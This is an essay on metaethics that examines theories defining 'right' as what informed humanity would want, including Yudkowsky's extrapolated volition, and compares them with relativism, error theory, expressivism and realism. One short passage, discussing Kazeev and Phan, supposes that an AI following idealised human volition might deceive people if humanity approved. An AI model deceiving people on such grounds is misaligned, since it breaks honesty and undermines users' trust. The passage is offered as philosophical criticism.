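# Defining morality as what a group would want: the objections, and the answers of relativism, error theory and moral realism

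## The proposal and the questions it raises

Bob says that abortion is wrong, and Sally says that it is not. Metaethics is the study of what their claims mean, whether either is true and what would make it true. Some answers define moral words by what people want. The most careful version defines "right" as what a group, usually all of humanity, would want if its members knew the relevant facts, had heard the arguments and understood themselves better. On this group-preference view, Bob is correct if informed humanity would want people not to have abortions, and otherwise Sally is.

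In 2008, the philosopher Richard Chappell used the pair as a counterexample to a version of the group-preference view defended by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence. Yudkowsky quoted the objection and replied to it in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008).

### Moral questions and questions about morality

Whether abortion is wrong is a moral question, while what kind of fact would make it wrong is a metaethical one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics*, people reach metaethics by stepping back from a particular moral debate and examining the assumptions that everyone in it shares. People can agree on one kind of question and still disagree on the other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics* points out that people with rival general theories of what is right may still agree about whether morality exists and what status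 it has. Bob and Sally could likewise both accept the group-preference view and continue to disagree about abortion.

*Normative Ethics and Metaethics* (2015) compares the division to the one between science and the philosophy of science. The comparison is useful, but the two fields are less separate than it suggests. If the group-preference view is true, then evidence about what informed people would want is evidence about the morality of abortion, and a psychologist's findings might in principle bear directly on Bob's claim. Someone who thinks moral facts have nothing to do with anyone's wants would consider those findings irrelevant.

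The idea that morality comes from human wills is very old. In Plato's *Republic*, Thrasymachus argues that justice is whatever serves the stronger. In Glaucon's milder account, people cannot reliably get their own way and are always exposed to the will of others, so they adopt common rules that leave everyone better off. Socrates rejects both views and argues that justice is a standard independent of human practice. The group-preference view is closest to Glaucon's. The large difference is that Glaucon describes rules people actually adopt and enforce, while modern defenders of the group-preference view appeal to what people *would* want.

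### What it takes for a moral sentence to be true

A truth condition is what the world must be like for a sentence to be true. "Nyx is a black cat" is true if Nyx is a cat and is black. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) pairs this sentence with the claim that Nigel has a moral obligation to keep his promise. At face value, both report a fact. Cognitivists accept this reading and hold that moral sentences state beliefs, which can be true or false. A cognitivist need not think that any moral belief is true, just as someone can understand the sentence about Nyx without believing that Nyx exists.

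Defenders of the group-preference view are cognitivists, and they can write their truth condition down:

> "X is wrong" is true if and only if humanity, under improved conditions, would want people not to do X.

Substituting abortion for X gives the condition under which Bob's sentence is true. Sally's sentence denies Bob's, so it is true whenever his is not. This makes her right if informed humanity would be content for people to have abortions, but also if informed humanity would be evenly divided. It would be odd for Sally to be right merely because people could not agree. Defenders of the view therefore have a reason to hope that informed people would come to want the same things, or else to add a rule for cases where they would not.

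### Five answers

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two questions separate moral realists from their usual opponents: whether moral claims purport to report facts, and whether any of them are true. Realists answer yes to both. Error theorists answer yes to the first and no to the second. Non-cognitivists, whose best-known modern representatives are the expressivists, answer no to the first. Relativists and defenders of the group-preference view also answer yes to both, so a further question is needed to distinguish them from realists: does the truth of a moral claim depend on what anyone thinks or wants, or on whose standards apply?

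| Position | What its defenders hold | Bob and Sally |
|---|---|---|
| Group-preference view | "Right" means, or refers to, what a given group would want under improved conditions. | One of them is right, and which one depends on what informed humanity would want. |
| Relativism | Moral claims are true or false only relative to the standards of a person or group. | If their standards differ, Bob's claim can be true relative to his and Sally's relative to hers. |
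| Error theory | Moral claims try to state facts of a kind that does not exist. | Bob is mistaken, because nothing is morally wrong, and Sally is mistaken too if she means that abortion has some moral status of its own, such as being morally permissible. |
| Expressivism | Moral sentences express attitudes or plans and do not describe facts. | Bob is taking a stand against abortion, Sally is refusing to take it, and their attitudes conflict. |
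| Moral realism | Some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. | One of them is right, and would still be right if informed humanity wanted the opposite. |

The border between the group-preference view and relativism depends on the choice of group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* lists the candidates: being right might consist in having the approval of the speaker, of the speaker and her friends, of her society, or of everybody. Choose "her society" and the result is a kind of relativism. "Polygamy is morally wrong", to take the example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004), may then be true relative to one society and false relative to another. Choose "everybody" and Bob and Sally answer to the same standard, whatever society each grew up in. (Relativism in this sense is a claim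 about truth. The observation that societies differ over morals is a separate matter, and so is the advice to tolerate those who differ.)

Expressivists also connect morality with wants, which makes them easy to confuse with defenders of the group-preference view. A person who says "I disliked the play" makes a report that could be false, while a person who boos shows the same dislike without reporting anything. On the group-preference view, Bob is reporting humanity's informed wants. Expressivists think he is doing something closer to booing, although modern expressivists have moved some way from raw feeling. Allan Gibbard, for example, bases his theories on the acceptance of norms and on states of mind similar to intentions. Expressivists can still make sense of a disagreement between Bob and Sally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021), some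 non-cognitivists take moral disagreement to be a clash between desires that cannot both be satisfied.

Richard Joyce, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism*, compares the error theorist to an atheist. The atheist takes "God loves you" as a claim that purports to be true, not as an expression of feeling, but thinks the world lacks what would make it true. Error theorists think the same of "stealing is wrong". *Error theory* stresses that they also deny that facts which depend on human minds could make such claims true. So an error theorist could grant every fact about what informed humanity would want and still deny that any of them makes Bob's claim true. Error theorists and defenders of the group-preference view disagree about how much has to be true for an act to count as "wrong".

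Realists disagree with defenders of the group-preference view about whether morality depends on minds. Joyce illustrates the distinction with a diamond, which consists of carbon whatever anyone believes but is worth $1,000 only because people value it at that. If everyone thought it worth more, it would be worth more. Realists think of wrongness as something like the carbon. Defenders of the group-preference view put it nearer to the price, but the likeness is imperfect. On their account, if all of humanity came to believe tomorrow that abortion is wrong, that alone would not make it wrong. Everyone could be mistaken, because what people believe today may differ from what they would want if they were better informed.

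### Three things a group can be said to want

That last point holds only because of the word "informed". "What humanity wants" could mean what the majority now thinks is right, what people actually prefer, or what they would prefer under improved conditions.

In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi distinguished between a single person's actual and informed preferences. Actual preferences are those the person's choices and statements indicate, while informed preferences are those he would have if he had all the relevant information and made full use of it. Harsanyi's example is Ron, who has a bad case of pneumonia. Medicine A is the best treatment and medicine B would be useless, but Ron believes the reverse and asks for B. Harsanyi calls this actual preference for B mistaken, and Ron's informed preference is for A because he would ask for it if he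 knew the medical facts.

A person's choices can differ from his informed preferences for reasons other than ignorance. Harsanyi also considers a drug addict who has thought the matter over, decided that he would be better off without the drug, and gone to a doctor for help, but still takes it when the urge comes. The addict may know all the relevant facts. Harsanyi counts the wish to quit as the addict's informed preference, even though his behaviour suggests otherwise. Harsanyi also sets aside what he calls spurious preferences, such as a neurotic's compulsion to wash his hands many times a day, or a taste that someone has talked himself into because it is fashionable.

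The drawback of these refinements is that informed preferences, unlike choices and statements, cannot be observed. Harsanyi calls them "theoretical constructs", and anyone who relies on them has to infer what a person would want in circumstances that may never arise.

Harsanyi proposed informed preferences as a measure of a person's true interests. Defenders of the group-preference view extend this idea to a whole group and use it to say what "right" means. They also tend to require exposure to arguments and better self-understanding, as well as information. Philosophers call this procedure for improving present wants idealisation, and the view depends a good deal on how much the procedure includes.

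The history of slavery shows why the distinction matters. In 1857 Chief Justice Roger Taney wrote the US Supreme Court's opinion in *Dred Scott v. Sandford*. It held that Dred Scott, an enslaved man suing for his freedom, was not and could never be a citizen. Taney argued partly from what white people had believed when the country was founded. In a passage reproduced by House Divided, an online archive at Dickinson College, he wrote that they had regarded Black people as "beings of an inferior order", had bought and sold them whenever there was a profit in it, and had treated the justice of this as "an axiom in morals as well as in politics".

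Taney was arguing for a conclusion, and he made opinion look more uniform than it was. Teaching American History's *Dred Scott v. Sandford* points to earlier decisions of the same court, in 1825 and 1841, that seemed to treat freedom as the natural condition of Africans and Europeans alike. But suppose Taney had been correct about the opinion of the time. If "right" means what the majority thinks right, slavery was right at the time, and an abolitionist who called it wrong was mistaken about what his neighbours thought. But he can't have been making that mistake, because he knew what his neighbours thought and was arguing with them for that reason.

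One repair is to count the views of the enslaved, which Taney's survey of opinion leaves out. This is an obvious improvement, but it makes the wrongness of slavery depend on how many people are enslaved, so slavery would not be wrong in a society with few enough slaves.

Actual preferences do little better. The people who traded in slaves showed by their choices what they wanted. A defender could weigh wants by strength as well as number, and an enslaved person's wish for freedom was surely stronger than a buyer's wish for profit, but the wants of enough buyers could still outweigh those of the enslaved. False beliefs had also shaped many of the wants being weighed.

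Slavery is harder to use as a counterexample if morality is defined by informed preferences. By Taney's own account, support for slavery rested on a belief that the people enslaved were inferior, which was false, like Ron's belief about medicine B. A critic would have to show that slavery's supporters would still have wanted it after learning the truth about the people they enslaved and listening to them, and records of what the supporters actually wanted cannot establish that.

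The example is consistent with the view but doesn't support it. Some slaveholders may have understood well enough what they were doing and wanted the money, and it is far from clear that more facts would have changed them. It is also too convenient for a defender to answer every ugly case in history by saying that people were not yet informed. That reply carries weight only if the defender has said beforehand what being informed involves, without making wanting the right things part of the definition.

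### Two charges

Critics bring two main charges against the group-preference view, and both apply even to the version with informed preferences.

One objection is that the proposal makes morality selfish. If "right" means what we would want, critics say, then doing right is a way of getting what we want, and morality is self-interest on a large scale. Slavery would be wrong because informed humanity would oppose it, when the reason seems to be what slavery does to the enslaved. Any creature outside the group would matter only as far as the members happened to care about it.

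The other objection, the moral-debate objection, is that the definition leaves people like Bob and Sally with nothing to argue about, or has them arguing about the wrong thing. If Bob's claim is about what Bob would want when informed, and Sally's is about what Sally would want, both can be true and the two don't disagree. G. E. Moore pressed a similar point in 1912 against the theory that moral claims report the speaker's own attitudes. If both claims are about what humanity would want, Bob and Sally do contradict each other, but what they thought was an argument about abortion is about the psychology of people under conditions that may never occur.

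## The view that "right" means what informed humanity would want

Neither charge matters much unless it holds against the best versions of the definition, which philosophers had been developing for decades before Yudkowsky took an interest in metaethics. In 1952 the American philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows all the relevant non-moral facts, can picture them vividly, has no stake in the outcome, is calm and consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. The observer need not exist, just as a court can ask what a reasonable person would have done without referring to any actual person.

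Firth limited the observer's knowledge to non-moral facts. Otherwise the definition would be circular, because an act would be right if someone who already knew what was right approved of it. On Firth's theory, the observer makes an act right by approving of it, rather than detecting that it is right, much as voters in a binding referendum make a proposal law by approving it.

Firth's standard doesn't depend on who is speaking. Bob and Sally make claims about the same observer, so they contradict each other. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends Firth on this ground. A theory can tie moral truth to a mind's reactions and still allow real disagreement if the standard is the same for everybody.

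David Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, which dates from 1989, replaced the observer with "us". He defined something as a value if and only if "we would be disposed, under ideal conditions ...". Sugar is disposed to dissolve in water even while it sits dry in a packet, and in the same way something can be a value although nobody values it yet. Lewis was defining value in general, not rightness. Michael Smith (1989), who defended a dispositional theory of rightness at the same symposium, did not see the two theories as rivals, because he thought a theory of rightness is best derived in part from a theory of value.

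Lewis called this theory subjective and said that it reduces facts about value to facts about our psychology. He denied that our beliefs about value are automatically true, since we may be wrong about what we would value under ideal conditions. He also denied, with less confidence, that different things would have been values if our dispositions had been different. He wrote that the theory does not quite imply this, but "it comes too close for comfort".

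Lewis observed that people investigating values ignore the possibility that something could be valuable even though we would never be disposed to value it. He thought the best explanation was that there is no such possibility. Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, doubts that people do ignore it. Someone can care a great deal about having spotless surroundings and still doubt that spotlessness is of great value. Lewis might answer that this person is really wondering whether he would still care under ideal conditions. That may be so, but it isn't obvious. Svavarsdóttir concludes that Lewis has not captured our ordinary concept of value, and she suggests defending his definition as a proposal to reform that concept. A defender who does this must show that the new concept would serve the purposes of the old one, but no longer has to show that people already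 mean this by "value".

### Three choices

Lewis said his definition raises questions, including which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. Anyone who defines morality by informed wants has to answer both and explain how to combine people's wants if they still differ once informed.

Bob and Sally mean the same thing by "right" only if the group includes both of them, which is a reason to make the group large. But a group as large as humanity includes people who might want appalling things even if they were informed. Anyone who holds this view must also decide whether "humanity" includes the dead, the unborn and small children.

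The conditions are harder to settle. Harsanyi's Ron needed only a medical fact. Firth's observer has much more than facts, and his lack of any personal stake is especially important because it prevents him from approving of whatever happens to benefit him. But by requiring impartiality, Firth puts something close to a moral ideal into a definition of morality. A defender who leaves impartiality out avoids this problem, but has to hope that informed people would be reasonably impartial anyway.

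What counts as right also depends on how people's wants are combined. Suppose informed humanity would divide 70 to 30 against abortion. Bob is right if the majority decides, but not if morality requires unanimity, in which case a single dissenter could keep anything from being wrong. A defender could also weigh wants by their strength. Firth has only one observer, so his view seems to avoid the problem, unless two people could both meet his description and react differently.

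### Extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky calls his version extrapolated volition. *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, introduces it with an example. A friend asks you for orange juice from the refrigerator. There is none, but there is lemonade, so you bring that because you think he would ask for it if he knew what was in the refrigerator. You have taken your model of how he decides (his "volition"), changed what he knows, and worked out what he would then choose.

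Yudkowsky extrapolates a person in three directions. The first is knowing more, and the second is considering more arguments. If you want revenge on the Capulet family, a long conversation about what revenge does to civilisations over time could change your mind, even if you learned nothing new about the Capulets. A flashing pattern that took over your brain would also change your mind, but that doesn't count, so Yudkowsky includes the standards by which you would, on reflection, tell valid arguments from things that merely alter you.

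The third direction is self-understanding. Suppose you want the law to forbid green shoes, and you believe you want this from good motives. If you could read a printout of your own emotions, you would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and you would drop the idea. Yudkowsky also adds some increase in self-control, which would help Harsanyi's addict, but Arbital leaves open which parts of a person ought to control the others. An ascetic and a hedonist would disagree about that, and the result could depend heavily on who was right.

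Yudkowsky thinks that when people ask what is right, they are asking for the output of a logical function, a rule that takes a description of a situation and returns a verdict. The rule is what would result from extrapolating their present way of deciding. It is enormous, and nobody can write it down. It starts from the things people already value, such as life, health, happiness and fairness, and includes whatever arguments would revise that list. Arbital lists several related theories in academic philosophy, including Harsanyi's and Peter Railton's theories of ideal advisers and Frank Jackson's moral functionalism.

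Taken strictly, the theory says that each speaker's "right" refers to what that speaker, as they are at that moment, would want after extrapolation. To get a standard for humanity, Yudkowsky relies on the factual claim that people with normal human brains are alike enough for their extrapolated wants to overlap a good deal. If that claim is false, Bob and Sally may mean different standards by "right".

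### Counting apples

Yudkowsky lists what the old concept of rightness did for people, which anyone offering a new account needs to know. Before reading any philosophy, most people believe that they can be wrong about what is right, that they can learn better, and that changing someone's brain does not change what is right.

One way to honour these beliefs is to suppose that rightness is a basic property attached to some acts like a little label, which people perceive imperfectly. Yudkowsky objects that there are no such labels and that brains would have no means of perceiving them. Even if they existed, it is unclear why anyone should care about them. Moving the label onto the murder of a child would not make the murder good. (Few realists would recognise their view in this picture, and some of them deny that moral facts are things we perceive at all.)

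He prefers to compare rightness with the number of apples on a table. No apple has a tag on it with the number six, and yet there are six apples. "Count the apples on the table" is a rule that takes the physical state of the table as its input and gives a number as its output. Given the table and the rule, there is a fact about the output, and this fact requires no extra ingredient in the apples. The convictions on Yudkowsky's list then have ordinary counterparts:

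| Conviction about right and wrong | Counterpart for the apples |
|---|---|
| A person can think that something is right and be mistaken. | A person can think there are six apples and be mistaken. |
| A division of a pie can be unfair even if none of the people eating it realise. | There can be six apples on the table when nobody is looking. |
| People can improve their moral views. | People can count again and correct themselves. |
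| A pill that makes murder seem right does not make it right. | A pill that makes you think there are seven apples does not add an apple. |
| However confused people are about goodness, they know it does not consist solely in making as many paperclips as possible. | However badly someone counts, he knows that the number of apples is not a paperclip. |

The comparison also covers the origin of the rule. History explains why human beings count things. If that history had gone differently, human brains might have applied some other rule to the table, but there would still have been six apples on it. Yudkowsky wants to treat the evolution of moral feeling in the same way, as something that explains why people ask the moral question but does not determine the answer.

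This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a fact must be either a physical part of the world or an illusion, but it helps less with the choice of rule. People who disagree about the number of apples can count them again, and hardly anyone disputes how counting works. We can identify addition without referring to any particular person's brain, but the moral rule is so complicated that Yudkowsky can identify it only as the one that certain minds are trying to follow, and other minds might follow a different one.

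He accepts this. His stock example is a machine that wants nothing except paperclips. In his view, such a machine need not have made any error of fact or reasoning, and it doesn't even disagree with us about what is right, but just isn't interested. He therefore gives up the idea that a valid moral argument should be able to persuade any intelligent mind. Arbital still counts the theory as a form of realism, because there is a fact about what the function outputs. The theory does not qualify under the definition of realism used here, because the choice of function depends on what somebody wants.

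Someone who misses the label might prefer to say that nothing is right, as error theorists do. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* compares this reaction to despair over the physics of heat. Suppose people valued warmth for its own sake and then learned that heat is only the disordered motion of particles. They could declare that nothing had ever been warm, or they could accept that warmth consists of moving particles and go on enjoying warm summers. The second reaction is plainly saner, but physics alone does not require it. *Rescuing the utility function* concedes that the advice to keep our values is itself a value judgement, which appeals to people who already have values to keep. An error theorist can also reply that moving particles do what we expected heat to do, such as melting ice, whereas a function that does not motivate the paperclip machine may not do everything we expected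 of rightness.

### The pill and rigid designation

In 2008 the philosopher Toby Ord summarized Yudkowsky's position to him as the view that "I should X" means that I would attempt to X if I were fully informed. Yudkowsky rejected this summary in *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008), although it seems to match the account above.

Yudkowsky asks us to imagine two calculators. When someone presses 2, + and 3, one tries to work out what 2 + 3 is, and the other tries to work out what it will itself display. Only the first can make a mistake, because whatever the second displays is the correct answer to its question. Yudkowsky thinks Ord's summary turns people into the second kind of calculator. In his view, a person who asks what is right is asking something like "What will keep my friends from getting hurt?", with many other concerns added, rather than "What will I decide?"

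He needs what philosophers call a rigid designator, an expression that keeps the same reference when we imagine the world otherwise, because how things actually are has already settled what it refers to. "Metre" is an example. For many years a metal bar near Paris defined the unit. If someone had heated the bar, it would have grown longer than a metre, and no one's height in metres would have changed, because the bar's actual length had already settled which length the word refers to.

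Suppose a pill would make you want to kill people, and no amount of information or argument would remove the desire. Let *E(m)* be the standard that comes from extrapolating a mind *m*. Let *a* be your mind today and *p* the mind you would have after taking the pill.

- On the flexible reading, which is Ord's, what you should do after the pill depends on *E(p)*. Since *E(p)* favours killing, killing would then be right. The pill would make murder innocent.
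- On the rigid reading, "right" as you use it today refers to *E(a)*, including when you talk about a future in which your mind is *p*. Since *E(a)* condemns killing, the pill would leave you wanting to do something wrong.

Yudkowsky adopts the rigid reading, which gives the answer nearly everyone would give. It also rules out making the world better just by changing your wants to match whatever is already there, which the flexible reading would allow.

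Ord asked Yudkowsky whether someone whose preferences change meant something different by "should" before the change, or was mistaken at one of the two times. On Yudkowsky's theory, the answer depends on the cause. If an argument that she would count as valid changed her mind, then her earlier extrapolation already took that argument into account, and she was mistaken before. If a pill changed her mind, she has started to use the word for something else. These two cases are clear enough, but much of what changes people's values, such as growing up, falling in love or fighting in a war, does so partly by teaching them something and partly by altering them as a pill would.

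### A verbal trick?

Yudkowsky had already replied to Richard Chappell's example of Bob and Sally when Chappell restated the theory as two claims. First, "right" means, roughly, "promotes X, Y and Z", where these are external goods such as happiness and fairness. Second, it means this because the speaker wants X, Y and Z, or would want them after suitable idealisation. The speaker's wants fix what the word refers to, as the bar fixed the length of the metre, but they are not part of what the speaker means by it. When Sally calls something right, she is talking about happiness and fairness, not her own psychology.

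Chappell credited this view with handling the pill case, fitting the way people talk better than simple subjectivism does, and needing nothing that a scientist would find spooky. But he did not think it went far enough. A counterpart of Chappell might have the deepest wants of a serial killer. If the counterpart said "Murder is right", he would be speaking truly, because his wants would have fixed a different reference for "right". He and the real Chappell would not be disagreeing. Chappell thought that moving the wants from the meaning of the word to the explanation of its meaning left the problem unsolved.

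His second reason for discontent was that if a speaker's fundamental values fix what "right" refers to, the speaker can know without investigation that those values are right, whatever they are. This is odd, because people do sometimes wonder whether their fundamental values are wrong.

Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote on the forum LessWrong as lukeprog, had a related worry that making "right" a rigid designator was a kind of trick, perhaps an unintended one. Yudkowsky can say "Murder would be wrong even if I wanted to commit it", just as a moral absolutist would, so a listener may wrongly assume that his theory shares the absolutist's picture of morality. Ord had made much the same complaint in 2008, when he told Yudkowsky that philosophers would commonly describe the position as relativism.

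Yudkowsky replied to Muehlhauser with an imaginary man called Gary. When Gary wonders what is right, he is wondering what would be fair or help people enjoy their lives, not what would match the state of his own brain. One can test this by offering him a pill to change his preferences. He will refuse it because it would do nothing for the things he cares about. Yudkowsky concludes that the rigid reading describes how Gary thinks.

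Another participant in the discussion replied to Chappell that human minds and others like them are the only places in the universe with any information about morality, so the more objective theory he wanted is impossible. The participant added that people can still make moral errors, because they know their own values imperfectly. Chappell answered that if nothing in the world meets the standard that moral talk sets, the honest conclusion is error theory. He also argued that imperfect self-knowledge only allows people to be mistaken about what their deepest values are, not wrong to have them.

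I think the suspicion of trickery goes too far if it means that the rigid reading is empty, since "metre" works the same way and nobody considers that a trick. Gary's refusal is evidence about what he means, but his murderous counterpart would, for parallel reasons, refuse a pill that made him gentle. Rigid designation explains why each keeps his own standard fixed when he imagines himself changing. It gives neither a reason to think his standard is better, and Muehlhauser was right that the phrase "even if I wanted to" can make it sound as though it does.

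### What an advanced AI should aim at

Before he explained "right" this way, Yudkowsky (2004) developed a similar idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* as the goal programmers should give to an artificial intelligence powerful enough to shape the future. He did not trust programmers, himself included, to write down the correct moral principles. He proposed instead that the machine work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It would then act where those wishes agree.

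In Yudkowsky's first example, a man named Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would not help him. In a harder case, Fred has decided to murder Steve. He says he wants to protect others, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody, a wish that would grow stronger as he matured. Yudkowsky concludes that the murder is not part of Fred's volition. This conclusion depends on Fred's wish to be a better person. If he were proud of his hatred, he would be much harder to improve by these means.

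The proposal also answers the third choice, how to combine wants. Yudkowsky opposed a majority vote and suggested that a strong, settled wish of 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused wish of 60 per cent. He also wanted to require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose our distant descendants would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we could not understand. He thought this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that already exist. He was still revising these rules as he wrote, and by the end of the paper he had demoted them to features that humanity might or might not choose to keep.

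Coherent extrapolated volition is a plan, whereas extrapolated volition is a theory of what "right" refers to, and a person can accept either without the other. An error theorist might support the plan as a fair way for people with different values to share a powerful machine. Someone who accepts the theory might think the plan too dangerous to try. The plan also has a fallback that the theory lacks. If human wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, Yudkowsky's machine was supposed to stop safely and call a programmer. If the extrapolation that fixes the meaning of "right" is equally chaotic, the word has no definite reference.

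Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, agree with Yudkowsky that an AI should not simply follow people's present preferences, but they object that his plan is "volitional all the way down", because it still judges correctness by what humanity would want. If idealised humanity approved of some well-meant deception, an AI that followed humanity's volition would deceive people. Kazeev and Phan would rather hold AI systems to fixed requirements of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, whatever humanity would want.

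Their objection describes the proposal accurately, but their own position also relies partly on what people want. They defend their requirements partly as preconditions for achieving almost any goal, and partly as what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want to deal with. The second defence appeals to idealised wants. As an objection to the theory of meaning, the complaint only restates what the theory's defenders believe, which is that only wants, suitably improved, can make something right. A critic has to say what else could.

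## Whether a morality built from wants is selfish

A critic can object that a morality built from wants is selfish without having a rival account of what makes things right. People often confuse two versions of this objection. The first is that anyone who acts on a want of his own acts selfishly, whatever he wants. The second is that members of a group can be perfectly generous to each other and still define morality in their own favour, at the expense of everyone outside the group.

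### Whose want it is and what it is for

Joseph Butler, an Anglican clergyman, answered the first complaint in sermons he published in 1726. He opposed the "selfish" theories of human nature that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Joseph Butler’s Moral Philosophy* associates with Thomas Hobbes and Bernard Mandeville. In *Five Sermons*, Butler distinguished a person's general desire for his own happiness, which he called self-love, from particular affections such as hunger, ambition and compassion. Self-love aims at something internal, the person's own enjoyment. Hunger aims at food, and compassion at someone else's relief. Project Canterbury, an online archive of Anglican texts, reproduces the older wording, in which these affections "rest in the external things themselves".

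Butler argued from the way pleasure works that not every desire is a desire for one's own pleasure. A hungry man enjoys eating food but not swallowing a stone, because he has an appetite only for food. The appetite must exist before the pleasure, so it can't simply be an appetite for that pleasure. This argument is weaker than it looks, since someone might want food only because he has learned that eating feels good. His appetite would then come before each pleasure but still serve a deeper want for pleasure in general.

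Butler's other argument is better. He granted that every affection belongs to the person who has it, the love of a neighbour included, and that the pleasure of helping belongs to the helper. But if this were enough to turn an affection into self-love, no creature could ever act from anything else, and nobody talks that way. A man who ruins himself for revenge is acting on his own want and is plainly not looking after his own interests. (Butler thought that most people took too little care of their interests, not too much.)

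The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* puts "desire ownership" first among the philosophical arguments for egoism, the thesis that people ultimately want only their own good. According to Moran (2025), in *Self-Love, Egoism, and the Distinctness of Persons*, Butler's answer depends on distinguishing the subject of a desire, the person who has it, from its object, what it aims at. I am the subject of all my desires, but they can aim at something other than me.

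Suppose Bob wants his sister not to suffer, even if he would never know about it. Someone offers him a choice. Either she will recover and he will receive a false report that she is in agony, or she will be in agony and he will receive a false report that she has recovered. He will forget the choice either way. If Bob wanted only his own peace of mind, he would choose the second option. Many brothers would choose the first, and it is hard to call them selfish without changing what the word means. The case also fills the gap in Butler's first argument, because choosing his sister's recovery leads to no pleasure for Bob.

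Bob's example shows that what a person wants can differ from what is good for him. If Bob never learns of his sister's pain, it isn't bad *for Bob*, but he still wants it to stop. Wants and interests are easy to confuse because Harsanyi used informed preferences to measure people's interests, but what humanity would want if it were informed could be very different from what would benefit humanity.

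### Wanting the pie and deserving it

Butler's distinction refutes the crude charge of selfishness, but there is a subtler one. In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote two dialogues about it, the second called *Is Morality Given?*. One character, Subhan, holds that moral talk is only ever about people's wants, while the other, Obert, thinks it is about something more. Yudkowsky warned readers that neither character speaks for him.

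If someone tells Obert "I want a slice of pie", Obert has no reason to doubt it. If the same person says that he deserves a slice, or that it is right for him to have one, Obert has good reason to be sceptical and ask why, so the two statements can hardly mean the same thing. Subhan suggests that, in the second case, the speaker is reminding Obert what follows from his own wish that hungry people eat. Obert asks why the speaker then becomes indignant when he gets nothing. A person struggling with a jammed door is frustrated, but he doesn't feel that the door has wronged him. Subhan replies that indignation evolved as a display, to warn the person who refuses to share and to rally anyone watching.

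Obert also describes a German who hides Jews during the Second World War because he thinks he must, though he dearly wishes he could stay out of it and keep his family safe. Subhan replies that one of the man's wants was stronger than the other. Near the end of the dialogue, Obert suspects that Subhan would describe anything a mind does as a more complicated want. The suspicion is fair, but it weakens the charge of selfishness more than Subhan's position. If "want" covers every motive, including a sense of duty that a person would love to be rid of, then doing what one wants is no evidence of selfishness.

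Obert's point about justification is harder to answer. People who campaigned for women's rights said that their society was doing women a great wrong, and their opponents then owed them a reply. If the campaigners had said only that they would personally prefer to treat women better, their opponents could have answered that they preferred otherwise, and the discussion would have ended. Similarly, opponents of slavery asked how it could be right to enslave people of another colour if it was wrong to enslave you and your family. Someone who thinks that morality is just preference can easily avoid this argument by saying that he likes his own family better.

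Yudkowsky replies that a want can be about fairness without being about anybody's wants. He contrasts moral values with personal preferences, whose justification depends on one's state of mind. A pill that made you like almond praline better than rocky road would give you a good reason to change your ice cream order, but a pill that made you indifferent to fairness would give you no reason to cheat people. He also gives the example of a pie that belongs to three people who worked equally hard for it and are equally hungry. Someone who cares about fairness is moved by the fact that three thirds are equal shares. "I deserve a third" can therefore be true even if the person cutting the pie doesn't want to share, and anyone who says it has to justify it by talking about work and hunger.

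This explains the difference between wanting the pie and deserving it, and it lets the campaigners demand an answer from anyone who cares about fairness. An opponent who doesn't care about fairness would not recognise any obligation to them, but he would be just as unmoved by a moral fact that had nothing to do with wants.

In the second dialogue, Subhan uses the ownership argument against Obert. He says that even if the moral law were written on a stone tablet, obeying it would be Obert's decision, and so his preference. Obert answers that the decision is his, but that this does not make the law consist of his preferences. He is right, and his answer helps both sides. A realist who keeps a promise only because it is right also acts on a want of his own, the want to do what is right. If that were selfish, realism would be as selfish as the group-preference view.

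The same mistake can do practical harm. Arbital describes a hypothetical programmer who must decide what goal to give a superintelligent machine. He reasons that any goal he chooses will originate in himself, so every choice is equally selfish and he might as well declare himself God-Emperor of Earth. The reply is that he is being a jerk and could ask which of his options would be the least jerky. He is right that any goal he gives the machine will be one he picked. But a programmer who picks "make everyone serve me" differs from one who picks "find out what people would want and help them get it", as Bob differs from a brother who asks for the pleasant report. The second programmer still has to decide who counts as "people".

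### Ten insiders and an outsider

Suppose that ten people, the insiders, can each gain 1 unit of well-being by taking something from an outsider, who will lose 20. They are fully informed, and they are the group whose wants define "right". Let *w* be the weight that an insider gives to the outsider's loss. If *w* is 0, he doesn't care about the outsider at all, and if *w* is 1, he cares about the outsider as much as about himself. An insider who otherwise thinks only of his own gain favours the taking when

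> 1 − 20*w* > 0, which means when *w* < 0.05.

All ten favour the taking if *w* is 0.04, which makes it right, and oppose it if *w* is 0.06, which makes it wrong. The outsider is the same and loses 20 in both cases.

The trouble can remain even when the insiders are unselfish towards each other. Suppose each insider cares about the other nine as much as he cares about himself. He now compares the group's whole gain of 10 with 20*w*, so he favours the taking whenever *w* is below 0.5. The table gives his balance of reasons in both cases, with a positive number meaning that he wants to take.

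| Weight given to the outsider (*w*) | Insider who cares about his own gain | Insider who cares equally about all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.04 | 0.2 | 9.2 |
| 0.06 | −0.2 | 8.8 |
| 0.4 | −7 | 2 |
| 0.6 | −11 | −2 |
| 1 | −19 | −10 |

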